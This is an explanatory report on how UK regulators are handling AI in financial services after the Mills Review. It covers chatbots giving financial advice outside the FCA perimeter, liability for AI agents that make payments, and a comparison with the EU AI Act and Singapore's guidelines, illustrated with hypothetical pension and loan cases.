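The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had described much the same dangers a year before Mills did. In an April 2025 paper on AI in the financial system, it was concerned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge risk together, that AI-driven trading could amplify market shocks, and that firms might not be able to switch quickly if one of a few AI suppliers failed. Much as Mills later advised, it chose to build up its monitoring first, so that it could judge whether and when further safeguards were necessary.

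The Bank has since sounded less willing to wait. When the regulators brought the first four suppliers under their oversight, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden, who sits on the committee, said that critical third parties "can introduce new forms of systemic risk", according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. Days before the Review came out, she suggested that agentic AI may need its own rules, which went further than anything Mills recommended.

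Mills's proposals would help the authorities see a problem sooner and respond to it together, but would do little to reduce firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers. No bank would have to use a different model from its competitors, or prove that its backup would still work if every other bank needed it on the same day. That may be reasonable, because forcing firms to spread their business across weaker suppliers could make each firm less safe, and a single bank has little influence over how many companies can build a leading model.

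The authorities could close part of the gap without new powers. The resilience rules already require firms to test against severe but plausible scenarios, and a dozen banks losing a popular AI model at the same time is surely one. If the FCA and the PRA asked those banks to run that test together on the same day, they would find out about the 1,800 temporary staff before a real outage made them necessary.

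## Which AI services fall outside the existing rules?

The rules described so far apply to financial firms and a few of their suppliers. But someone who asks ChatGPT whether to cash in her pension may not be dealing with a financial firm. Mills estimates that about 9 million UK adults already ask financial questions of general-purpose AI tools, which the FCA regards as outside its remit.

### The three-part test

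A person or firm needs FCA authorisation to carry on a specified activity, such as giving advice or arranging a deal, in relation to a specified product, such as a pension, a share or a mortgage. This applies only if they do so "by way of business", which Mills explains as continuously and for commercial purposes. A man who tells his sister to move her pension doesn't need authorisation, because he isn't advising her as a business.

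Whether a business needs permission depends on what it does, whatever its industry. Mills notes that even a dentist may need it, for example if they arrange loans for patients' treatment. The technology a business uses makes no difference, so an investment firm that replaced its advisers with a language model would still need permission to advise.

The test is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Suppose a subscriber who pays £20 a month asks whether to keep her investment fund, and the chatbot tells her to sell it and buy a named alternative. Funds are specified products, and a recommendation to sell one looks like advice. The company behind the chatbot runs it continuously and for money. But the chatbot also writes cover letters and fixes code, so the company could argue that it is not in the business of giving financial advice, or that it only sells software that the subscriber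 uses to advise herself.

EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* reports the FCA's position that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably come under it. Fatchett (2026), a lawyer, writes in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", though he accepts that there are "genuine legal complications". Mills also treats the point as open, since he wants lawyers to examine how the business test applies to general-purpose tools. A court might read the perimeter differently from the FCA.

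Distinguishing AI tools by what they were built for will also become harder. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT users, at first only in the United States, could connect their financial accounts to it. An assistant with access to someone's bank balance is still general-purpose, but it has much of the information an adviser would ask for at a first meeting. The insurer Aviva and the comparison site MoneySuperMarket have launched their own apps inside ChatGPT. Customers could get ChatGPT's assessment of a policy and a regulated insurer's quote in one conversation, and Mills warns that they may not know which company is responsible for what.

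### Advice, guidance and targeted support

Regulated advice means a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. Guidance gives people information or narrows their options without telling them what to do. "You can usually take a quarter of your pension tax-free" is guidance, while "you should take £9,000 out of yours" is likely to be advice.

Only about 9% of consumers use traditional regulated advice. To help some of the others, the FCA now lets authorised firms offer targeted support, which means recommendations designed for groups of customers with common characteristics. For example, a pension provider might suggest a fund to customers in their forties who hold all their savings in cash. Targeted support covers pensions and investments, but not mortgages or debt.

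A general-purpose AI tool can be more personal than this, because it can use whatever a customer types or uploads. Regulated firms told Mills that they face restrictions on providing similar support. As a result, general-purpose tools can give more tailored answers than regulated firms, despite having fewer obligations.

Mills thinks the boundary between advice and guidance is clear at levels 1 and 2 of his autonomy spectrum and starts to blur at level 3, when AI makes personalised recommendations. The levels are less useful here than elsewhere, because a chatbot may give a personal recommendation even to someone who uses it purely as a tool and moves all their money themselves.

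### One pension question, asked three times

In an invented example, Maria is 58 and pays the basic rate of income tax. She has £80,000 in a pension and £9,000 of credit card debt at 24%, which costs her about £2,160 a year in interest. She wants to know whether to clear the debt with money from her pension.

If she takes only tax-free cash, she receives the full £9,000. If she takes an ordinary lump sum, only a quarter of it is tax-free, so she owes £1,350 in tax (20% of the other £6,750) and is left with £7,650. The lump sum would also reduce how much she can pay into a pension each year with tax relief.

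A financial adviser would ask Maria about her income, savings, health and household before making a recommendation, which must suit her. If the adviser overlooked the tax and she lost £1,350, she could complain to the firm and then, at no cost, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

A firm offering targeted support would ask Maria enough questions to place her in a group, perhaps people over 55 considering a first withdrawal. It might suggest that this group take tax-free cash first and leave the rest invested, which would save her the £1,350. But it might never learn about her credit cards unless it had designed the group around debt. She could complain to the ombudsman about this firm too, although the ombudsman would presumably consider whether the suggestion was reasonable for the group, not whether it was the best answer for her.

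The chatbot would answer Maria in seconds. It might explain both methods, take her debt into account and refer her to a free debt charity, which would be better help than targeted support, at no charge. Or it might only tell her to withdraw £9,000. Mills says consumer protection law may sometimes provide redress for harm outside the perimeter, but he cites the Law Commission's 2025 finding that how well it works can depend on the context. Maria would have to persuade the AI company to pay her £1,350, or sue it.

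| | Financial adviser | Targeted support | General-purpose AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the answer | Maria's full circumstances | The group she belongs to | Whatever she types or uploads |
| Standard under FCA rules | Must suit Maria | Must suit the group | None, in the FCA's view |
| If the answer is wrong | The firm, then the ombudsman | The firm, then the ombudsman | The AI company, or a court |

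The comparison shows how important it is for Maria to know that she is relying on the chatbot's answer at her own risk. It doesn't show that she should avoid the chatbot, because if she can't afford an adviser, her alternative may be to guess.

### What people believe about their protection

Many people don't know that they have no formal route to recourse if something goes wrong after they use a general-purpose AI service for financial advice. Only 40% answered this correctly in Yonder Consulting's survey for Mills. The other 60% either didn't know or believed that some protection existed. Mills does not give the split, which matters because people who know they are unsure may be more careful than those who believe they are protected. Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults online from 21 to 29 April 2026. All had a current or savings account, as 98% of adults do, and Yonder set quotas for age,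 gender, ethnicity, region, housing tenure and internet ability so that the sample would resemble the population.

A smaller FCA survey in July suggests false confidence is common among young investors. It covered 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some. EconoTimes reports that about 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI to help them invest, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated.

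The Yonder figures on trust are less alarming than some summaries suggest. While 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, 36% disagreed. In the executive summary, Mills reports only the 26%, as people who "trust" these tools for financial advice. Among people who already use AI for their finances, however, 57% agreed. These users are the most exposed to a bad answer, and Mills doesn't report how many of them knew they had no recourse.

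Some of the findings are based on few people. Only about 100 people, or 2% of the sample, had sought debt advice in the past year. Of these, 45% had used AI to help, but even with a perfectly random sample, the true figure could easily be between 35% and 55%.

Yonder also described three imaginary services and asked people whether they would use each one if it were available now:

- 36% would definitely or probably use AI that reviews their accounts and makes recommendations.
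- 30% would use AI that also takes actions but asks permission each time.
- 20% would use AI that acts by itself within goals they had set.

These services correspond roughly to levels 3, 4 and 5 of the autonomy spectrum, so even the most popular one is at the level where Mills thinks AI starts to resemble regulated advice. A fifth of adults is a lot of potential customers for a service that hardly exists yet, though people often don't use things they say they would.

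### The study Mills recommended

Mills's first recommendation calls for a study of general-purpose AI tools. It would look at how people use them for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm results, and whether regulated firms face unfair competition. Lawyers would examine how the rules on advice, promotions and arranging deals apply to a conversation that may move between all three.

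Mills suggests "conducting" the study within three to six months, but elsewhere he wants it "finalised" in that time. He published the review on 6 July 2026, so the study would have to be finished between early October 2026 and early January 2027 to meet the second wording.

At the end, the FCA would choose between three courses, which Maria's question helps to distinguish:

- **New guidance.** The FCA could explain when a chatbot's answer becomes regulated advice. If it decided that a recommendation like Maria's does count, AI companies would have to obtain authorisation or stop their tools from giving such answers to UK users.
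- **A request for legislation.** The FCA could ask the government to move the perimeter, perhaps by creating a new regulated activity. The Treasury would decide, and Maria might wait years for any protection.
- **No change.** The FCA would keep monitoring the tools, and Maria would still bear the risk herself.

New guidance is the quickest way to change how the rules are applied, but the FCA cannot use it to extend the present test to general-purpose chatbots if the test does not already cover them. If it does cover them, some companies may have been giving advice without permission for years, which would give the FCA an awkward enforcement problem.

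Commercial arrangements could strengthen the case for intervention. The chatbot's maker has a reason to favour a pension provider that pays it a fee for each customer the chatbot sends, but no obvious reason to favour any provider if Maria's subscription is its only income from her. Mills is concerned that referral fees, paid placement and preferential routing could become established before anyone oversees them.

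### Powers for later

In the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to consider seeking stronger powers, including over critical third parties. Two of his suggestions concern services outside the FCA's regulatory perimeter.

The first involves the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury designate an activity and the FCA then set rules for anyone who carries it on, without requiring full authorisation. If the Treasury designated automated recommendations about pension withdrawals, for instance, the FCA could require a chatbot to ask about tax before answering Maria, without treating its maker as a financial adviser. Mills wants the FCA to have "direct" powers under the regime, presumably so that it could designate activities itself. This would be faster, but he doesn't discuss the objection that it would let a regulator extend its own remit, a decision that now belongs to ministers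 who answer to Parliament.

The other suggestion is to give the FCA direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. The Competition and Markets Authority can use the Act to set conduct requirements for the most powerful digital companies and, separately, to fine businesses that break consumer law. Mills does not specify which powers he means. Conduct requirements would help if the company behind a dominant assistant favoured providers that paid it. Consumer law would be more relevant if an AI company misled people about how reliable its financial answers were.

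Both proposals would require legislation. Any rules the FCA then made for automated recommendations would in effect be AI-specific, but they would apply to AI companies and would not change banks' obligations.

### How one report produced opposite headlines

Compliance Week's "no new rules" headline is about authorised firms. The Next Web's *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* describes the same proposals but is concerned with the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The law firm Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review* makes both points, saying that the Review relies on established frameworks but raises important questions about the future regulatory perimeter.

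The headline's "weigh" fairly describes what Mills recommends, but "models" is less exact, because the first recommendation concerns tools and what people use them for. A bank may run the same model in its own app, where the FCA's rules already apply to the service. Mills does separately list "systemic oversight of model providers" among the foundations that agentic finance needs, so the headline has some basis in the text.

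On 6 July, the FCA published advice to consider a study. Other outlets went further than the Review. Koopman (2026), in *FCA eyes tougher AI rules as Brits turn to chatbots*, reported that the FCA itself had called for tougher oversight. Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* reported that the FCA was already considering whether to bring the chatbots under oversight.

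### Agents that buy and pay

An AI tool that acts for a customer fits poorly with existing payment rules, which are based on a person approving each transaction. In open banking, which lets customers share account data and make payments through other companies' apps, the customer has to click "approve". Mills says this form of consent cannot work for an agent that acts days or weeks after receiving its instructions.

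The UK also has no register of companies that operate AI agents and doesn't require anyone to verify them. According to Mills, a bank therefore can't reliably distinguish a customer's real agent from an impersonator. Payment and technology companies are developing their own solutions. Mastercard and Visa are piloting agent payments, while Stripe and OpenAI have built a protocol that lets agents buy from businesses. These systems don't all work together, and a customer who cancels an agent's permission on one platform may have to cancel it again on another.

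Liability may depend on whose AI agent the customer uses. Suppose a nurse tells an agent to renew her car insurance for less than £600. It buys a policy for £540 but tells the insurer that she drives only for leisure. She has an accident on her way to work, and the insurer rejects her £4,000 claim. Her spending limit didn't protect her because the agent stayed within it.

Mills sets out who might be liable when a customer uses an AI agent to choose an insurance policy. If she uses an agent in her bank's app, the bank could be liable. If she uses a comparison site's agent, the site could be liable for selecting the policy and the insurer for the policy itself. If she brings her own independent agent, she might be responsible for the selection herself. Mills thinks this last arrangement could also serve consumers best, because an independent agent can search the whole market without favouring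 its owner's products.

Uncertainty about liability also affects banks. A bank that might have to pay for another company's mistake will sensibly ask the customer to confirm every step, which protects the bank but removes most of the reason for using an AI agent.

### Would conditions for agents be new rules?

In his fifth recommendation, Mills suggests that an agent should have, at a minimum, valid instructions, a mandate that the customer can revoke, and a verifiable link to the person it represents. The mandate would state what the agent may do and within what limits. Mills also wants the FCA to clarify who is liable and what records firms should keep. In the nurse's case, the mandate and the records would show whether she had told the agent about her journey to work.

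Some of these conditions need not mention AI. A rule that anyone acting for a customer must prove their authority could apply to both an AI agent and a daughter with power of attorney. But a register of AI agents, or a requirement to test them before they can make payments, would apply only when a customer uses AI.

If an agent's maker is outside the perimeter, the FCA could not impose the conditions on it directly, but it could tell banks and insurers to deal only with agents that meet the conditions. An AI company would then have to comply to do business with UK financial firms. This could work well for agents that connect openly, but it would be less effective against an agent that logs in with the customer's own password, because the bank might think it was dealing with the customer.

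Any requirement the framework adds would be new, even if the framework builds on existing regulation, as Mills wants. At level 5, some existing rules would probably have to change too. For example, if a payment rule requires a person's approval, guidance can't remove that requirement. The change might loosen the rule for agents that meet the conditions, so firms could welcome it, but it would be hard to describe as no new rules.

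Mills admits that his preferred route, Open Finance, may develop more slowly than AI agents spread, so agents could be moving savings and buying insurance before the standards exist.

### Who wants the boundary moved

Most of the regulated firms that responded to Mills were concerned about unfair competition from AI tools that can search, inform and recommend from outside the regulatory perimeter. The authorities could address this by regulating the tools more or by restricting firms less. Mills leaves room for the second option. If AI becomes more reliable, he suggests reconsidering whether targeted support could become more individual. According to Investment Week's *FCA's AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'*, leaders of wealth and advice businesses particularly liked the parts of the Review about making advice cheaper and finding other ways to provide guidance. Regulated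 firms have a commercial interest in both options, but that doesn't make their complaint wrong.

Consumer and debt advisers were more worried about harm. They told Mills about people who had first asked general-purpose AI services for help and been given incorrect information. Advisers then had to guide them back to safer choices, which can be difficult because a false belief may still influence people after it is corrected.

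The views of AI companies are harder to assess because Mills reports some technology providers' expectations about how quickly AI will improve, but not whether they would accept financial regulation. He has not observed technology companies trying to make financial services a core business. If they are not, some might respond to stricter rules by making their chatbots refuse questions like Maria's. That would mostly hurt people who cannot afford an adviser, who would lose free help that is often useful. This risk is probably the best argument for studying the tools before regulating them.

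### What the FCA had done by December 2026

It was still unclear in early December whether the FCA had begun the perimeter study. Pressure for an answer had grown over the autumn. Hughes (2026) reported in *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* that, at the start of September, members of the House of Lords challenged the FCA over whether it should regulate platforms such as ChatGPT.

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the fullest account of its response on 19 October in her speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). According to EconoTimes, she said the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work. The EconoTimes report doesn't identify the seventh or mention any start to the perimeter study. The July survey of young investors provides some of the evidence such a study would need, but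 it doesn't resolve the legal questions.

Rusu also asked the makers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice. Good disclaimers might mean that more than 40% of people know they have no recourse, but they would not get Maria her £1,350 back. The FCA also plans to work with industry, other regulators and leading AI companies on a framework for the identity, authority and accountability of AI agents, which closely resembles the fifth recommendation. EconoTimes reports no deadline for either the disclaimers or the framework.

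Two FCA officials gave rather different impressions of how settled the perimeter is. Rusu said the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice was becoming blurred, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026). Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said it would not be advocating legislative change on AI despite the risks, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). If that is its settled position, the FCA has already ruled out one of the three courses Mills wanted it to choose between after the study, along with the new powers he suggested for later. The Treasury could still move the perimeter without a request from the FCA.

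## What would AI-specific rules have added?

The European Union's AI Act is the closest existing example of the AI-specific rules that the Mills Review did not propose. The Act will give lenders extra duties if they use AI rather than staff to assess borrowers in the EU. Comparing it with UK law shows what British borrowers might have gained from similar rules, and what lenders would have had to do.

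### The EU's duties on lenders and insurers

The AI Act became law in 2024 and covers every industry. It bans a few uses of AI and puts its heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, includes two from finance. One is assessing whether individuals are creditworthy, with an exception for AI used to detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Car insurance, home insurance, savings and investment advice are not on the list.

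Most of the duties fall on the "provider", which develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A "deployer" is a firm that uses a system. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, contains both definitions. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer, while one that buys a model is normally only the deployer, unless it rebrands or substantially modifies it.

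Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for a high-risk system:

- **Risk management.** Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep the assessment up to date while the system is in use.
- **Data quality.** Use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and check them for biases that could lead to discrimination.
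- **Documentation.** Write a technical file before launch, and give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits.
- **Logging.** Build the system so that it records its own operation automatically.
- **Human oversight.** Design it so that a person can understand its output, override it and stop it.
- **Accuracy.** Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

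The provider must also run a quality management system, sign a declaration that the AI system complies, and register it in an EU database.

Deployers must follow the system's instructions, give oversight to trained people with real authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must tell people when the system is used to make decisions about them. Before first use, a deployer in either of the two financial categories must also assess who could be harmed and how it would respond, and send the results to the authorities. To limit duplication, the Act lets financial firms meet some of these duties through the governance systems that financial law already requires.

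A firm that breaches the main duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies, so a small lender with a turnover of €40 million could pay at most €1.2 million. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended this lower cap to somewhat larger companies but did not change the maximum amounts.

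### The postponement

The duties on credit and insurance do not apply yet. EU lawmakers adopted the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, two days after the FCA published the Review, and moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the postponed uses and warns firms not to treat the change as a broad pause on AI regulation.

Rathi had cited the EU's difficulties as evidence that it legislated too early and that early rules go out of date. The reasons given in the amending regulation support the first claim better than the second. Technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late, which made the burden on firms heavier than lawmakers had expected. Lawmakers did not describe the credit duties as obsolete.

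Other changes in the same regulation give Rathi's second point some support. Apps that make fake nude images of real people had spread since 2024, so lawmakers added a ban. They also softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, partly because it burdened smaller companies. Within two years, parts of the Act had proved too narrow or too demanding. Parliament and governments were able to correct them, but it took another law.

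Under the transition rules, a credit model already in use on 2 December 2027 stays outside the duties until its design changes significantly. A lender that launches a model in November 2027 therefore avoids obligations that a competitor launching one in January 2028 must meet, and it has a reason to keep the old model after a better one is available.

It is also unclear when retraining would bring an old model within the rules. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which covers changes that the provider didn't plan for in its first assessment of compliance, but an old model will never have had such an assessment.

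### One refused loan under UK law

In a hypothetical case, Grace applies online for a £6,000 loan and is refused three seconds later. She earns £34,000 and has never missed a payment. But the lender's model penalises anyone whose income has dropped in the past two years, and hers fell for nine months while she was on maternity leave.

The lender gets 10,000 applications a year, half of them from women. It refuses 500 women and 100 men solely because of the income penalty. In its own records, people whose pay had recovered, like Grace, were no more likely to default than other borrowers.

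The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's data protection rules on automated decisions. Previously, a lender could let software make a significant decision alone only if the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. It can now rely on more legal grounds, although tight limits remain for sensitive data such as health and ethnicity. In exchange, it must give Grace information about the decision, let her put her case and contest the result, and arrange for a person to step in if she asks.

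These safeguards apply only when no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. An employee who confirms one refusal a minute probably isn't meaningfully involved. But if an employee read Grace's file and had the authority to overrule the model, Grace probably wouldn't have these particular rights. If nobody looked at her application, she could ask for a review, send three payslips and get her loan, but the other 599 people may never ask for a review.

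The Equality Act 2010 fits the pattern better. It prohibits a service provider from applying a criterion that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, even unintentionally, unless the criterion is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The penalty excludes 10% of women and 2% of men. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, but the lender would struggle to defend the penalty as proportionate when its own records show that it doesn't predict default for people whose pay has recovered. Grace could claim compensation in a county court, including for injury to feelings.

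To do so, she would need to know that the penalty exists and whom it affects, which she won't learn from a refusal email. She might get part of the answer by using her data protection rights, but those cover only her own data, not the other applicants'. She may therefore never discover that she has a strong claim under the Equality Act.

It also protects only certain characteristics, such as sex, race, disability and age, though lenders may take age into account if they rely on relevant and reasonably reliable information about risk. Self-employment is not a protected characteristic, so the self-employed borrowers in the earlier example would have to rely on other rules.

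The FCA's lending rules, in its Consumer Credit sourcebook, require firms to make a reasonable assessment, based on sufficient information, of whether a customer can afford to repay. They apply whether a model or a person makes the assessment. But their main purpose is to stop firms lending to people who can't repay, and they give nobody a right to a loan. The specific record-keeping rule covers loans that a firm makes, so it is of little use to someone the firm turned away. The Consumer Duty requires firms to monitor how different groups of customers fare, which would do more to reveal the 500 women's refusals.

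### The same loan under the EU Act

If Grace lived in Dublin and the EU duties were in force, the lender would have had to examine its data for bias, assess the risk of discrimination and record both before she applied. If it had tested past applications honestly, it would have found the difference between 10% and 2% and could have removed the penalty before refusing anyone.

After a refusal, Grace could ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Her right to have a person review the decision would come mostly from other EU laws. Data protection law restricts fully automated decisions, and the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 2026, gives borrowers human review of automated credit assessments. Much like the UK's rules, both work without a special category for AI.

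| | UK law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Data protection impact assessment; product testing under the Consumer Duty | Risk assessment, technical file, signed declaration and registration |
| Training data | No general rule for lenders' models, but biased results may be unlawful | Must be representative and checked for bias |
| Human involvement | Review on request after a fully automated decision | Oversight built into the system, even if staff decide |
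| After a refusal | Rights to contest the decision and to claim for discrimination | Right to an explanation |
| An unfairly high price | Consumer Duty | Covered only if it comes from assessing creditworthiness |

The two systems overlap, even though only one has AI-specific rules. UK data protection law already requires an impact assessment before a lender uses automated profiling to make decisions with significant effects. Under both systems, lenders are also expected to find and deal with discrimination.

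The EU's rules mainly add a fixed set of evidence that firms must keep. To show that a UK lender tested for bias carelessly, the FCA would have to argue about what a prudent firm would have done. An EU lender without a technical file has broken the law even if it has harmed no one, and a supervisor can quickly establish that the file is missing. This makes enforcement easier, and it would help a conscientious compliance officer get a budget.

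Under the Act, however, the provider of a credit model assesses its own compliance and signs its own declaration, with no independent inspection before launch. A lender determined to ignore the 500 women could produce orderly paperwork that also leaves them out, although it would then have signed a document that an investigator could later use against it. Pre-launch testing under the Consumer Duty has much the same weakness.

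Firms might also value the Act's permission to use sensitive data to detect bias. A lender can't easily test whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group if it doesn't know applicants' ethnicity. The permission first covered providers of high-risk systems, under strict safeguards. In July EU lawmakers extended it to deployers and to other AI systems where strictly necessary. UK law has a more general provision for using such data to monitor equality of treatment, but a clear statement about AI might reassure British lenders.

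### Where the UK test reaches further

UK law is broader than the EU Act in several ways. Daniel, who paid 10% on his loan because a model predicted that he wouldn't shop around, may have a case under the Consumer Duty. Under the EU Act, his lender could argue that the high-risk duties don't cover its pricing model, because the model predicts inertia rather than assessing creditworthiness. A driver whom an AI system overcharges for car insurance would have a similar problem, because the only types of insurance Annex III covers are life and health.

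The Act's definition of AI leaves another gap. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the text, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". An old-fashioned scorecard gives fixed points for income and years at an address, and its owner may be able to argue that it infers nothing. If that scorecard deducted points for a drop in income, Grace would get the same refusal. She would still have the same claim in the UK, where the law applies to the refusal however simple the software was.

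Copying the EU list would also not have closed the gap around general-purpose tools. Pension advice is not on the list, so the high-risk duties would probably not have applied when Maria asked a chatbot about her credit card debt. The Act has separate rules for companies that make general-purpose models and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but neither would have got back the £1,350 she paid in tax.

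Fines under the AI Act go to the authorities, and the Act itself gives people no right to compensation. European borrowers have to seek it under other laws, as British borrowers do.

### Singapore's middle course

Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has written at length about AI without making a binding rule. Its guidelines on managing AI risk, issued on 7 October 2026, apply to all financial institutions and every kind of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations: clear accountability for AI risks, controls from a system's development to its retirement, management of suppliers' AI, and effort in proportion to the risk. As in the UK, firms remain responsible for AI that someone else develops or runs for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions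 remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

Singapore's guidelines give firms time to prepare. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that the first parts take effect on 7 October 2027 and the rest a year later. The first stage covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers detailed controls on each AI system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. A summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025), describes the same structure in the draft, along with expectations about the staff and skills firms need to use AI.

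The guidelines do not bind firms as a statute does. Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* explains that breaching MAS guidelines is neither a criminal offence nor grounds for a civil penalty. But MAS can consider a firm's poor observance when it assesses the firm's risk, and may require the firm to fix the deficiencies. If Grace's problem arose at a Singaporean lender, MAS would probably contact the lender, but the guidelines would give Grace no claim.

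The PRA's SS1/23 on model risk has much the same status. Conventus Law considered the draft Singapore guidelines less prescriptive than the EU Act, but still expected firms to need major work to comply with their detailed controls. MAS also supplied practical help first. In March it published a handbook with case studies, developed with 24 financial firms.

Singapore has not settled the hardest questions ahead of other countries. Tan reports that MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agentic AI. Respondents to MAS's earlier consultation strongly supported a principles-based approach, as respondents to Mills did, and the same caution applies to their support.

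### What the comparison can show so far

In an annex to the Review, Mills sorts eight jurisdictions by whether their AI regulation covers the whole economy or individual sectors, and by how prescriptive it is. He classes only the EU (for high-risk systems) and China as prescriptive. The UK's approach is sectoral and based on outcomes, Japan and Australia rely on voluntary guidance, and the United States has a light federal approach alongside a growing variety of state laws. He expects no international consensus by 2030.

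Mills calls Singapore's approach "voluntary", which was fair in July but now understates what its supervisor expects. His verdicts on the UK and EU are balanced. He credits the EU with a common framework and a baseline of legal certainty, but notes that adding the AI Act to existing financial rules creates complexity. He credits the UK with flexibility, but acknowledges that it may need to make its rules clearer. His tables describe how each system works, but include no figures on whether borrowers are better treated or firms use more AI under one than another.

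Nobody can yet measure those effects for the EU's credit duties, which don't start until December 2027, or for Singapore's guidelines, which start only two months earlier. Some firms may have delayed or redesigned products in anticipation, but that would be evidence of how firms respond to uncertainty and prepare for rules, more than of what the finished rules do. A better test would be to compare refusal rates, complaints and new products at EU and UK lenders before and after the EU duties start. Even that comparison would be difficult, because lenders that keep their old models will remain outside the new duties.

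The argument that AI-specific rules would give firms certainty looks weaker than it did in 2024. A lender that wants to know what counts as "appropriate" accuracy needs the technical standards, and their lateness was one reason for the delay. Until they exist, "appropriate" is about as vague to a compliance officer as "reasonable steps". If the standards are good, EU lenders could have clearer instructions than British lenders.

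The argument for checking before harm occurs is still the stronger one. Grace's lender could have found the problem in data it already held, and would have been more likely to find it if it had a duty to check, record the result and sign it. The UK could adopt that duty without the rest of the EU Act, and could apply it to scorecards as well as AI.

### UK firms with EU customers

Some UK firms will have to follow the EU AI Act anyway. According to Osborne Clarke's text, it applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. A lender in Leeds that uses AI to score applicants in Ireland would have to meet the Act's duties for those applicants, as well as any UK rules that apply.

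A lender with customers in both Britain and the EU could run two models, or build one to the EU standard and use it for everyone. Using one model may be cheaper, since two would need much of the same testing and paperwork. British customers would then benefit from the EU's checks before launch, although the FCA could not enforce them. A lender with only British customers would not have this reason to do the extra work.

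## Can guidance make the existing rules clear enough?

Less than six months before Mills advised against rushing to write rules, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the regulators of doing too little about AI. The committee, which scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, asked the FCA for guidance by a set deadline. Like Mills, it did not call for an AI rulebook.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

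The Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the MPs thought regulators were not doing enough to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets, and urged them to abandon a "wait and see" approach. The MPs also criticised the Treasury, according to Sagar's *Regulators and govt are 'not doing enough' to manage AI risks* (2026). Linklaters' summary says the committee believes that waiting exposes consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

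The inquiry took almost a year. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the committee received 84 written submissions and corresponded with six major AI and cloud providers. It found that 75% of UK financial firms were using AI, with insurers and international banks furthest ahead. It also heard that some senior managers struggled to assess opaque tools. Many customers are therefore exposed to a risk that some managers don't understand well. The evidence doesn't show how many customers AI has harmed, but the MPs argued that regulators should not wait for that information before acting.

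The law firm HFW lists three recommendations:

1. The FCA should publish guidance on how its rules apply to AI and on senior managers' accountability for harm.
2. The FCA and the PRA should run stress tests designed for AI.
3. The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties.

The guidance was due by the end of 2026. The MPs wanted it to cover consumer protection and how well senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee. HFW notes that the committee cannot impose legal obligations, so the authorities were free to decline. HFW also reports a concern that confusion about the rules could slow AI adoption, which is similar to Mills's argument for clarity.

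### How the authorities responded

The FCA kept its view that the rulebook was flexible enough. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it committed to guidance on best and poor practice instead of new rules. This is a weaker form of the comprehensive, practical guidance the committee of MPs had asked for, because examples may leave firms to work out for themselves how the FCA interprets a rule.

The FCA announced the Mills Review a week after the MPs reported, but Mills says he started work in late 2025, so the Review can't have begun as a reply to them. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) presents it as following the MPs' criticism. Ropes & Gray counts the Review as part of the FCA's response, which the firm calls "incremental".

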